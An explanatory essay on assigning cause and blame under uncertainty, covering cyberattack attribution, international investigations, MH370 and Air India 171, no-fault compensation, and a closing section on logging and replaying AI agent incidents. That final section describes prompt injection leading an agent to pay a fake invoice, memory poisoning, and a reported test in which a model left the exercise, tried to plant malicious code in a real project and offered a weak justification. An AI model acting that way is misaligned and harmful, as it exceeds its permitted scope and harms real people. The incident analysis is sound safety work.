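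*b* × *y* + (1 − *b*) × (*y* − 1) = *y* − (1 − *b*)

The defender should therefore retaliate when *b* is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, the defender needs to be more than 75 percent sure to retaliate.

**Blaming the usual suspect encourages others to attack.** Suppose countries A and B attack equally often. The evidence points to B after 80 percent of B's attacks and 20 percent of A's, and there are no false alarms. When the evidence points to B, B is guilty 80 percent of the time, so the defender retaliates against B.

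Now suppose A starts attacking twice as often. Evidence pointing to B is then more likely to come from one of A's attacks. The probability that B is guilty falls to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67 percent, so the defender no longer retaliates against B. Because suspicion has shifted toward A, B can attack up to 50 percent more often before the probability climbs back to 75 percent.

Attackers can deliberately make their attacks look like another country's. American officials say Russia used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that the most tempting countries to imitate are those that attack often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. A defender that watches only its worst enemies therefore makes it easier for other attackers to avoid blame by imitating them.

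**Better attribution can weaken deterrence.** Another of their examples has a single attacker with 1,200 opportunities to attack. The defender retaliates only if it is at least 50 percent sure that an attack took place. At first, the only evidence is traffic from the attacker's servers, which appears after three-quarters of attacks but also on a quarter of the occasions without one. The defender then discovers a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of attacks.

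| | Before the discovery | After it, same number of attacks | After the attacker adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| Attacks with the code | Not known | 75 | 100 |
| Attacks with server traffic only | 225 | 150 | 200 |
| False alarms with server traffic | 225 | 225 | 200 |
| Chance that server traffic alone means an attack | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The code is perfect evidence when the defender finds it, but its absence makes a false alarm more likely. Server traffic alone is now only 40 percent likely to mean an attack, so the defender stops retaliating for it. Retaliating whenever the code appears isn't enough to deter the attacker, because in this example the attacker gains a third as much from an attack as it loses from retaliation, and the code appears in only a quarter of attacks. The better evidence therefore increases the number of attacks from 300 to 400, the point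 at which server traffic alone is again good enough evidence for the defender to retaliate.

Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the new evidence often points to the wrong country, because the defender may then become too unsure to retaliate against anyone. In the model, however, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks whose source is clear. The harmful effects also depend on attackers knowing what the defender can detect.

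The defender could avoid the problem in the table by committing in advance to retaliate for server traffic even without the code. Baliga and colleagues find that the best commitment always reduces attacks, though it may involve retaliating less after the most ambiguous evidence. This commitment also means sometimes punishing a country that the defender thinks is probably innocent, which may be effective but is hard to call fair. The model's defender also treats a country's past attacks as evidence that it is guilty of this one, which many philosophers would reject as a basis for blame.

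A government that doesn't know who attacked it has a safer option based on the Corfu case. It can ask the country whose servers carried the attack to preserve the records, explain what happened and stop any further attacks. If that country refuses, the government can object to the refusal without claiming to know who the attacker was.

### International bodies that investigate attacks and outbreaks

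A finding from an international body may persuade countries that distrust an accusation from a rival government. The best-developed example concerns chemical weapons. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) named those responsible for several attacks in Syria, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The following year, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation attribute attacks itself, and it set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do so.

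The team names a perpetrator if it has "reasonable grounds" to believe they were responsible. This requires enough reliable evidence to convince a sensible person, but less than a criminal conviction would. In 2023 the team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in the town of Douma in 2018. It also examined the claim that rebels had staged the attack and found no solid evidence for it. The team can't convict anyone, but after its first report the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation.

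No comparable body exists for outbreaks. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate a suspected biological attack, and the WHO studies disease outbreaks, but neither is clearly responsible for an outbreak that might be natural, accidental or deliberate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, has proposed a permanent Joint Assessment Mechanism for such cases.

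| Body | What it investigates | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team | Chemical attacks in Syria | Who was responsible |
| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | Suspected use of chemical or biological weapons | Whether someone used them, but not who |
| SAGO, the WHO's advisory panel | Origins of new diseases | Which origin the evidence supports |
| Joint Assessment Mechanism (proposed) | Outbreaks of unclear origin | Whether the source was natural, accidental or deliberate |

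A permanent body could have trained staff and agreed methods ready before an outbreak. It could arrive while samples are fresh, and would not have to negotiate its mandate with a government already under suspicion. But it would face three problems.

**Access.** Syria's government refused to cooperate with the OPCW team, so the team had to rely on witnesses, satellite images and samples that others had collected. Investigators can't simply force their way in. In the Corfu case, the Court ruled that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel without permission, partly to obtain the mines as evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. Sometimes access comes only with a new government. OPCW experts were visiting suspected weapons sites in Syria within months of the fall of Assad's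 government in December 2024.

**Independence.** Governments pay for international bodies and often influence who works for them. Experts may also have conflicts of interest. The team that the WHO sent to Wuhan in 2021 included Peter Daszak, whose organisation had funded research at the Wuhan institute. Choosing investigators before an outbreak would help, because nobody would yet know which countries or laboratories to investigate. The body should still replace anyone who turns out to have worked with a suspect.

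**Secret evidence.** Intelligence agencies may have the best information but refuse to publish it, sometimes for good reasons. In the Corfu case, Britain withheld certain naval orders from the Court, citing secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against Britain. A permanent body could let a few members examine secret material in private, but the accused state could not then answer it. The body would do better to use secret information to decide where to look, and to accuse a state only if the evidence it can publish is sufficient.

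## Investigating and compensating without a finding of fault

Air accident investigators often get the kind of access that Syria and China refused to international inspectors, partly because accusing people is not their job. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the rules for their investigations in *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. *Annex 13* makes preventing accidents the only purpose of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Some compensation schemes also leave fault aside, so that victims can collect money without proving that anyone did wrong.

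### Who investigates a plane crash

The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation. If the plane comes down in international waters, the country that registered it leads instead. The countries of the airline, the designer and the manufacturer may also send representatives to take part. A country whose citizens died has fewer rights. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that that country's experts may visit the scene, see the facts that investigators release and receive the final report.

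This brings in the people who know the aircraft best, but they often have the most to lose. It helps that they usually want different answers. A manufacturer would rather learn that the pilots made a mistake, and an airline would rather learn that a part failed.

Annex 13 also protects what investigators collect, including witness statements, cockpit recordings and medical information. A mechanic who expects prosecutors to read his statement may not admit that he skipped an inspection, and then nobody will check whether other mechanics skip it too. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) adds that any proceedings about blame must be separate from the safety investigation.

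The protection has limits in court. Under Annex 13, a court or other designated authority may release protected material if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. In 2016 England's High Court ordered investigators to give police the film from cameras in a jet that had crashed at the Shoreham air show, but not the pilot's statements. American law bars investigators' conclusions about the cause from damages trials but allows their factual findings. English civil courts can admit the whole report, so a claimant may use a document written to improve safety as evidence of fault.

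### What investigators know about MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. About 40 minutes later it disappeared from air traffic controllers' screens. Military radar showed it flying back across the Malay Peninsula, and it kept sending automatic signals to a satellite for hours. Analysts concluded from those signals that the flight ended in the southern Indian Ocean. Pieces of the plane have washed ashore, but nobody has found the main wreckage or the flight recorders.

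In their final report, published in July 2018, Malaysia's investigators said they could not determine the cause of Flight MH370's disappearance. *New report says it's still unknown why Flight MH370 disappeared* (Masri, 2018) reports that the lead investigator, Kok Soo Chon, said the plane had turned back under manual control. The team could not identify a plausible system failure that would explain the flight, but it lacked the evidence to rule one out (Malay Mail, 2018). It also could not rule out third-party involvement.

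The manual turn does not establish why the plane changed course. A pilot heading for the nearest runway because of a fire would turn the plane by hand, and so would a hijacker or a pilot planning to crash. AIN's *Manual Inputs Likely Changed MH370 Flight Path* (2018) reports that technical faults alone probably did not cause the changes of course, which does not rule out any of the three.

The investigators did find failures that did not depend on the cause. Controllers were slow to react when the plane vanished between Malaysian and Vietnamese airspace, which delayed the search and rescue. The battery in the data recorder's underwater beacon had also passed its expiry date in 2012. But neither failure is likely to have changed the outcome. The Conversation points out that rescuers first searched the wrong sea, along the planned route, so starting earlier might not have helped. The ships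 that later listened for the beacons were probably in the wrong place too.

Malaysia's civil aviation chief, Azharuddin Abdul Rahman, resigned over the report's findings about the controllers the day after it came out. He was accountable for their conduct even though nobody had shown that it led to any deaths.

An Australian-led search for MH370 covered 120,000 square kilometres of seabed before it ended in January 2017. Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, then searched in 2018 and early in 2026. It resumed on 6 December 2026 and plans to search an area of about 7,400 square kilometres for 60 days, according to Gartland's *Malaysia confirms resumption of Ocean Infinity search for MH370* (2026). Inquisitr's *MH370 search resumes more than 12 years after plane vanished* (2026) reports that Malaysia will pay the company $70 million if it finds the wreckage and nothing otherwise.

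So it is too early to call the cause permanently unknown. Searchers took almost two years to recover the recorders of Air France flight 447 from nearly 4,000 metres down in the Atlantic, and both were readable. But even if MH370's recorders have survived, the voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound. The plane turned back about seven hours before the flight ended, so unless the recorder lost power early, it has erased anything said in the cockpit during the turn. The data recorder kept 25 hours of data and could show how the controls moved, but not who was operating them.

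### New rules before an answer

Regulators changed several rules without waiting for the wreckage.

- **Tracking.** Since 2018 airlines have had to know the position of large planes over oceans at least every 15 minutes. Large planes built since the start of 2024 must also send their position automatically every minute when they are in distress, for example after losing all engine power.
- **Beacons.** The underwater beacons on flight recorders must now last 90 days, up from 30. French investigators had already recommended this after the Air France crash in 2009, so MH370 strengthened an existing case.
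- **Cockpit recordings.** ICAO's standard requires large planes built since 2021 to keep 25 hours of sound. In 2024 the US Congress ordered American airlines to fit such recorders to older planes as well, by 2030.

A distress tracker might not have activated while MH370 cruised steadily south, but it would probably have reported the final descent, which would have been enough to find the wreck.

These changes are valuable whatever happened to MH370, because they protect evidence. They do much less to prevent another disappearance, because a fire and a hijacking call for different precautions and nobody knows which would have helped MH370. They also take effect slowly, since many of the rules apply only to new airliners and older ones often fly for more than 20 years.

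### Why planes carry flight recorders

Flight recorders were invented in response to crashes that investigators struggled to explain. In 1953 David Warren, an Australian fuel chemist, was helping to investigate the loss of several Comets, the first jet airliners. He realised that a recording from the cockpit might have revealed what went wrong, and built a prototype. Australian officials showed little interest until an airliner crashed off Mackay, Queensland, in 1960, killing all 29 people. The inquiry never found the cause, but it recommended flight recorders. Australia became the first country to require them in the cockpit.

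A modern airliner carries two kinds of flight recorder, sometimes in one box. The data recorder stores hundreds of measurements, including speed, altitude, engine power and the positions of controls. The voice recorder captures the pilots' speech and other cockpit sounds, such as alarms and clicking switches.

A flight recorder's memory sits inside an insulated steel or titanium shell. Manufacturers test it at 3,400 times the force of gravity, in a fire of 1,100°C for an hour, and at the water pressure found 6,000 metres down. Most planes carry at least one recorder near the tail, which tends to hit the ground last.

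### Air India flight 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed less than a minute after leaving Ahmedabad for London. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Investigators soon recovered 49 hours of flight data and two hours of cockpit audio, according to FLYING's *Air India Crash Investigation Focuses on Fuel Switches*.

India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later. About three seconds after take-off, the switches that supply fuel to the two engines went from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart. Fortune (2025) reports that one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't. The AAIB's report did not identify who was speaking or explain why the switches changed.

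SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, treats the AAIB's *Preliminary Report, B788 (VT-ANB), vicinity Ahmedabad, India, 2025* (2025) as confirming that one of the pilots moved the switches, while the Federation of Indian Pilots suspects an electrical fault. Chitra's *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash* describes simulator tests that the federation believes support its suspicion. But a simulator reproduces only the faults its designers programmed, so it is a poor way to discover a new one.

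The switches are hard to move by accident, because a pilot has to lift each one over a lock. In 2018 the American regulator warned that the lock might not work on some Boeing planes. Air India did not carry out the suggested inspections, which were voluntary. Like the missing spade at Bhopal, that omission matters only under some explanations. The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) reports that Boeing found nothing wrong with a switch it examined after a pilot's complaint in February 2026. That switch came from another flight, so the test is weak evidence about the crash.

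India's Supreme Court has told the captain's father that his son is not to blame. The judges may have meant to comfort a bereaved man of 91, but nobody had established that his son was blameless. The father wants a retired judge to lead a separate inquiry. Roy reports in *Air India crash probe nearing completion* that the government opposes this and in November asked the court for two to three more weeks to finish the investigation. The AAIB had expected a draft final report in October. At the time of the November hearing, the preliminary report was still the latest official finding on the cause.

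A similar dispute followed the crash of EgyptAir flight 990 in 1999. American investigators concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs had sent the plane into the Atlantic, but they did not determine his reason. Egypt had the same recordings and blamed a mechanical fault. Cockpit cameras might settle arguments about who moved the controls, though they would not show why. American investigators have recommended them since 2000, but pilots' unions object to constant filming.

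### What airlines owe passengers' families

The Montreal Convention of 1999 governs compensation on most international flights. A passenger's family must prove its financial and other losses and show that an accident on board caused the death, but the family does not have to show what caused the accident. A fire, a hijacking and a pilot's deliberate act can all count as accidents.

The airline must pay proven losses of up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies), or roughly $210,000, per passenger even if it did nothing wrong. This limit has applied since 28 December 2024. Below the limit, the airline's only defence is that the passenger, or the person claiming, contributed to the harm. It must also pay any proven loss above the limit unless it can show that it and its staff were not at fault, or that someone else was entirely responsible.

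Suppose a family proves a loss of $1 million.

| Cause of the crash | First $210,000 | Remaining $790,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot's careless or deliberate act | Airline pays | Airline pays |
| A faulty part, with no fault by the airline | Airline pays | Airline owes nothing if it proves this, but the family may sue the manufacturer |
| Unknown | Airline pays | Airline usually pays, because it cannot prove that it was not at fault |

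Permanent uncertainty about the cause therefore hurts the airline more than the family, whereas it defeated the claim brought by the owners of the *Popi M*. This is fair to families, who have no access to the airline's records, though an airline may have to pay for a disaster it could not have prevented.

In December 2025 a Beijing court ordered Malaysia Airlines to pay 2.9 million yuan, about $410,000, to each of eight families of MH370 passengers. The award covered the deaths, funeral costs and emotional distress. The passengers had been legally declared dead, so the families did not have to wait for the wreckage to be found. Each award was more than twice the fixed limit that applied in 2014, about $175,000. Families in dozens of other cases had already settled.

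In 2018 a US federal judge in Washington dismissed the MH370 lawsuits against the airline and Boeing because Malaysia was the more suitable place to hear them, and an appeals court agreed in 2020. Neither court decided why the plane had disappeared.

### Vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents

Some schemes go further than the Montreal Convention and compensate people without considering fault at all. The American vaccine injury programme dates from 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Its table lists vaccines, injuries and time limits. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccination, for example, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows that something else did.

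The table replaces an argument about each patient with one general rule. Suppose 100 people suffer a listed injury within the time limit, and 30 of them would have suffered it without the vaccine. If nobody can tell which 30, the programme pays all 100. That costs more than proportional liability, but all 70 people whom the vaccine injured receive a full award. People whose injuries are not listed must prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused them, which is much harder.

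Nuclear law deals with a different uncertainty. A reactor accident might be the fault of the operator, the designer or a company that supplied one valve. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of Western Europe, victims claim only against the operator, which is liable whether or not it was careless. This rule, known as channelling, means that victims don't have to find out which company failed and only one company needs to buy insurance.

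| | American vaccine programme | Nuclear accidents under the Paris Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A fund financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents | The operator, through compulsory insurance or other financial security |
| What victims must prove | A listed injury within the time limit, or causation if it is not listed | That the nuclear accident caused their loss |
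| Caps | $250,000 for a death and $250,000 for pain and suffering, as set in 1986. No fixed cap on medical costs | Countries may cap the operator's liability, but at no less than €700 million per accident |

Neither scheme removes every question about causation. If cancer becomes more common near a damaged reactor, each patient must still show that radiation was responsible. Most people who claim that a COVID-19 vaccine injured them face a similar problem. The United States placed those claims in a separate programme that demands strong scientific evidence, and by mid-2025 the programme had compensated only a few dozen of roughly 14,000 claims.

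Caps can also leave victims short. Japan did not cap nuclear operators' liability, and TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, has paid more than ¥10 trillion since the 2011 disaster. The law had required it to hold only ¥120 billion in insurance or similar cover, about 1 percent of what it has paid, so the government had to lend it the rest.

### Deterrence without fault

The economic objection to these schemes is that people take less care if they don't have to pay for the harm they cause. A vaccine manufacturer pays the same 75 cents whether its product injures one person in a million or ten. The US Supreme Court also ruled in 2011 that families can't sue over a vaccine's design, so deterrence depends mostly on regulators. Some evidence for the objection comes from car insurance. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that American states had more traffic deaths after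 they limited drivers' liability under no-fault laws, though other researchers have found little effect.

The objection has less force when the party that pays can also reduce the risk, as a nuclear operator can. In the United States, if the damage from an accident at one reactor exceeds its insurance, the operators of all the others must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. This gives them a reason to watch each other. But channelling liability to operators weakens deterrence for suppliers. Partly because of Bhopal, India's 2010 nuclear law let operators recover money from suppliers of defective parts. Foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell there, however, and parliament dropped the provision in December 2025.

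Other incentives can make up part of the difference. A scheme can charge dangerous operators more, and a regulator can fine or close them before anyone is hurt. Airlines have a further incentive because passengers may avoid them after a crash.

### Whether victims get a reckoning

A family can be compensated without learning what happened or whether anyone did wrong. Relatives of people killed on flight 171 have demanded the recordings. The Pioneer's *AI-171 crash victims’ kin seek black box data* (2026) quotes Romin Vahora, who lost three relatives, asking "what guarantee do we have" that a summary is accurate. He also asked why the AAIB had published part of the cockpit conversation if the recordings had to stay secret. The complaint is reasonable because one ambiguous exchange led many people to suspect the pilots, who could not reply.

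The AAIB answers that Indian law absolutely prohibits it from giving cockpit recordings to the public or an outside committee, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash* (2026). Annex 13 also bars the public release of cockpit sound, but it lets a court weigh whether to allow other disclosure. A judge could listen in private, or let the families' experts listen if they agree to keep the recording confidential. That would address much of the families' distrust without making the dying pilots' voices public.

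People who demand a reckoning are usually told that other proceedings can provide one. After the Fukushima accident, TEPCO had to compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, while a parliamentary commission investigated and in 2012 called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". Prosecutors at first declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel forced a trial of three former executives. The courts acquitted them, and Japan's Supreme Court made the outcome final in 2025. In a separate civil case, a court had ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, but an appeal court reversed that order, also in 2025. Many residents were bitterly disappointed, but they had still received compensation and a public account of the failures, neither of which depended on a conviction.

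Separate proceedings are useful only if people can start them in time. The Montreal Convention normally gives families two years to sue an airline, and for flight 171 that period ends in June 2027. Vahora said in July 2026 that the families were waiting for the final report before taking legal action. If the report is late again, they should sue without it, because the airline will owe them the first part of their losses whatever the investigators conclude.

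## Recording what an AI system did and finding the cause from the record

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. If it does harm, investigators need a record of those steps, which has to be made while the agent is working. Flight recorders are useful because regulators decided before the crash what a plane must record, but developers of AI agents mostly decide for themselves what to record.

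Suppose a company's agent pays a $400,000 invoice that turns out to be fake. The cause could lie in any of eight places.

| Possible cause | What might have happened |
|---|---|
| Model | Training left the underlying model prone to trust anything that looks official |
| Instructions | The company told the agent to pay every invoice within a day |
| Retrieved data | The agent consulted an out-of-date list of suppliers |
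| Tool | The program that checks bank details failed and returned "valid" |
| Permissions | The agent could pay any amount without asking anyone |
| User | An employee told the agent to skip the usual checks |
| Attacker | A fraudster hid a command to the agent in the invoice's text, a trick known as prompt injection |
| Another agent | A second agent, which was supposed to screen invoices, passed this one |

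Several of the eight explanations may be true at once. If a fraudster hid a command in the invoice and the agent had no spending limit, both may be but-for causes, the first as the trigger and the second as an enabling condition. Requiring a person to approve large payments could have stopped this payment under any of the eight explanations. Investigators can find out from the company's settings whether it had such a rule before they know anything else.

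### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent, and are present every time anyone uses it. Contextual factors, such as a vague request or a malicious web page, are specific to one use. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes the agent made in noticing information, interpreting it, choosing an action or carrying it out. The term "cognitive" doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

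A cognitive error is the last cause in the sequence, and it usually results from causes in the other two groups. So "the agent misread the invoice" is a poor place to end an investigation, as "the pilot made a mistake" would be.

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have three kinds of evidence: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Logs alone are not enough because some causes lie outside any single conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. Reaching that conclusion required a record of what had changed between versions, which one user's log would not show.

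Public information about incidents is usually not detailed enough to establish the cause. In 2025 researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public sources that Copilot's filters had not stopped the instructions. But they could not tell whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognized that they were not and followed them anyway, and these two faults may need different fixes.

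Agents that keep notes from one task to the next are harder to investigate because, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "past events become future causes". Suppose a fraudster plants a false account number in an agent's memory in March, and the agent uses it for a payment in June. The June log will show only that the agent consulted its notes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the views of 23 experts, therefore recommends recording everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory. It also recommends recording which agent handed work to which.

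### A minimum log

A log is an automatic, time-ordered record of what a system received and did. To help tell the eight causes apart, a log would need to contain at least the following.

| What to record | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model and the surrounding software | Which system to test, and who else is using it |
| Full context: instructions, user's request, retrieved documents and memory | Whether a false statement or hidden command reached the model, and from where |
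| Random seed | Whether a rerun is repeating the original random choices |
| Every tool call and its result | Whether the agent asked for the wrong thing or the tool did the wrong thing |
| Changes to memory | When a false belief or planted instruction first entered the system |
| Permissions in force at the time | What the agent was able to do without help |
| Human approvals, with what the person saw | Whether anyone checked the action and knew enough to refuse it |
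| Times, and a link from each step to the steps whose output it used | In what order things happened, and what could have influenced what |

The record includes the random seed because a language model usually chooses each word partly at random. The seed is a number that determines those choices, so a computer that starts from the same seed can draw the same random numbers again.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and developers should keep that text. It may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan to cheat. But Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action, so investigators should treat it as useful evidence that needs checking.

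### Why a log does not identify the cause

A log may show that an invoice contained a hidden command and that an AI agent then paid the invoice. The agent might have paid even without the command, because the invoice looked ordinary. Investigators can check by replay, which means running the recorded sequence again, often with one element changed. Here they would remove the hidden command and see whether the agent still paid.

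Everything else has to stay the same, including the random choices. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows why, using an artificial agent that takes four steps.

1. An irrelevant step picks 0 or 1 at random, and nothing uses the result.
2. A retrieval step picks 0 or 1 at random.
3. Another irrelevant step picks 0 or 1 at random.
4. A tool call copies the retrieval's number 90 percent of the time and uses the opposite number otherwise.

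The outcome is the average of the retrieval's number and the tool call's number. (In Mahale's notation, *q* = 0.9 is the chance of copying and *w* = 0.5 is the weight on the retrieval.) In the recorded run both numbers were 1, so the outcome was 1. To measure a step's effect, an investigator redraws that step's number and reruns the later steps many times, then compares the average outcome with the recorded one.

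Suppose the later steps use fresh randomness. When the first irrelevant step is rerun, the retrieval after it is rerun too, and now picks 0 half the time. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, so the irrelevant step scores −0.50, the same as the retrieval. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this example, so more reruns would not separate them.

Now suppose the later steps reuse their original random numbers. If we rerun the irrelevant step with a new random number, the retrieval still returns 1 and the outcome doesn't change. If we rerun the retrieval with a new one, it returns 0 half the time. In those cases the tool call copies the 0 and the outcome drops to 0.

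| Step | Score with fresh randomness | Score with the original randomness |
|---|---|---|
| First irrelevant step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval, the decisive step | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second irrelevant step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

An investigator who hasn't kept the original randomness could therefore blame a step that did nothing.

Even when the randomness is kept, a score of zero doesn't rule out a step as a cause. On about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. If the retrieval picked 1 on such a run, the tool call used 0 and the outcome was 0.5. Changing the retrieval to 0 with the same randomness makes the tool call use 1, and the outcome is still 0.5. The retrieval is the decisive step, but it scores zero like the irrelevant ones because its direct effect and its effect through the tool call cancel out. Holding the tool call at its recorded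 value as well would reveal the direct effect, which is −0.25 on this run.

A zero is also meaningless for a step that always gives the same result. If the program that checks bank details approves everything, rerunning it a thousand times will produce a thousand approvals, and it will seem to have had no influence. Investigators would have to force a rejection and see what the agent did next.

Sound methods can identify different steps as the cause because they answer different questions. Mahale compared two methods on 60 runs of the example. Jaineet Shah's method looks for the point at which the outcome was settled, and it identified the tool call every time. Mahale's own method looks for the step that made the most difference, and it identified the retrieval 52 times. An investigator who reports "the cause" should say which question the method was meant to answer.

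The example is deliberately simple, and real agents may take hundreds of steps. Mahale designed a test for a real decision-making system but had no suitable one to run it on. The example is good evidence that careless replay can mislead, but it can't show how often this happens in practice.

### Audita: a record that several companies can trust

Replay also depends on a record that no one has falsified. If agents from three companies run a warehouse together and a robot injures someone, each company has a reason to edit its own logs and dispute the others'. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a system for this situation that combines a tamper-evident record, in which any later change or deletion can be detected, with a method for grading responsibility.

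Every agent signs its messages with a secret digital key. Each message lists the earlier messages it responds to and its intended effect. At regular intervals the system computes a short code from all the recent messages and the previous code, then publishes the new code. If someone later alters an old message, the codes recomputed from the record no longer match the published ones.

After an accident, the analysis goes through these stages:

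1. Someone defines the harmful outcome precisely, for example that a robot came within half a metre of a worker.
2. Audita traces the messages that led to it.
3. It discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. If a robot arm was locked, a command to swing it can't have hit anyone.
4. It looks for the smallest sets of commands that would have prevented the outcome if they had been different, sometimes while holding other conditions as they were.
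5. It grades each set, and reruns the events to check that the change really would have prevented the harm.

The grade is:

1 ÷ (number of causes in the set + number of conditions held fixed)

A command that was necessary for the accident scores 1. If two commands were each sufficient, each scores 1/2, because preventing the accident means changing both. The two arsonists, who would escape blame under the but-for test, likewise score 1/2 each. The five directors who voted unanimously to cancel a safety test would score 1/3 each, because three votes would have had to change to reverse the decision.

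A court would be making a mistake if it used these grades to set proportional damages. The directors' grades add up to 5/3, so they can't be shares of the blame, which would add up to 1. The grades aren't probabilities either, since a company that certainly helped to cause the harm can have a grade of 1/2.

A high involvement grade doesn't prove fault. Someone could set up a malicious agent to cause an accident only after an innocent agent sends a routine message, which makes that message a but-for cause of the accident. Du and Chen simulated 600 attacks of this kind. The innocent agent scored 1 for involvement in all of them, but Audita never found it culpable, because Audita also checks whether each agent broke a duty registered in advance. Audita can treat a failure to act as a cause in the same way, such as when an agent doesn't send a stop signal it should have sent.

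The findings on fault are reliable only if those duties are sound. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but not the facts, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8 percent of cases. A company that wrote undemanding duties for its own agents would seldom be found at fault.

Audita makes three assumptions.

- Investigators can rerun the system exactly. If they can't, its results are only statistical.
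- Agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination outside it, Audita missed some of the responsibility, though it did not blame anyone wrongly.
- Nobody steals a signing key. A thief could otherwise send commands in someone else's name.

Audita works out an agent's grade of responsibility under every version of events that fits the surviving record, and reports the range. If someone deletes the message that proved an agent's responsibility, the agent's grade might go from exactly 1 to somewhere between 0 and 1, so the deletion doesn't clear the agent. In 450 tests, the range always included the true grade. Audita also lists each missing message with its author, but the author may not be the one who deleted it. A court would still have to decide whether to count the missing messages against whoever controlled the record.

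The usual alternative is to give the log to a language model and ask it who was responsible. Du and Chen cite results from the Who&When benchmark, where the best such methods named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent. When they ran the three standard methods on the benchmark's 184 logs with a different model, the methods named the right agent in 41 to 51 percent of cases and the right step in 26 to 34 percent. Audita did no better, with 41 percent for the agent and 32 percent for the step. Much of Audita's advantage comes from rerunning events, which these static logs don't allow.

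Audita did much better where it could use replay. On a team of AI agents solving school mathematics problems, its average error in grading responsibility was 0.16, against 0.59 for a language model reading the log. Part of that advantage arises because the "correct" grades came from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses. All the tests were simulations, with no physical robots. Computing time doubles with each additional candidate cause.

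The most worrying result is that the language models named a culprit in all 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, although Du and Chen allowed the answer "none". Audita never named one in these cases. An organisation that asks a chatbot to find the guilty party in a log is likely to be given a culprit even when nobody is at fault.

### What replay showed about a real incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious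 code into a real software project. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security staff discovered the problem after noticing unusual data transfers, and no real-world harm resulted.

The logs showed what the model did. They also included its written reasoning, in which it described the project's maintainer as a character invented for the exercise. That error was a possible excuse for the attack. If it caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack.

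In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replay. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack, added information showing that the maintainer was a real person, and let the model continue. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses, so nobody was at risk.

The model kept attacking no matter how much of this information they added. Yet when they asked it directly, it said more and more often that an attack would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

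Missing information was therefore probably not a but-for cause of the attack, and the reason the model gave looks more like a justification than a cause. Its grounds were also weak. One of its grounds for treating the maintainer as an AI was that the project contained a file written for AI coding assistants. A human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

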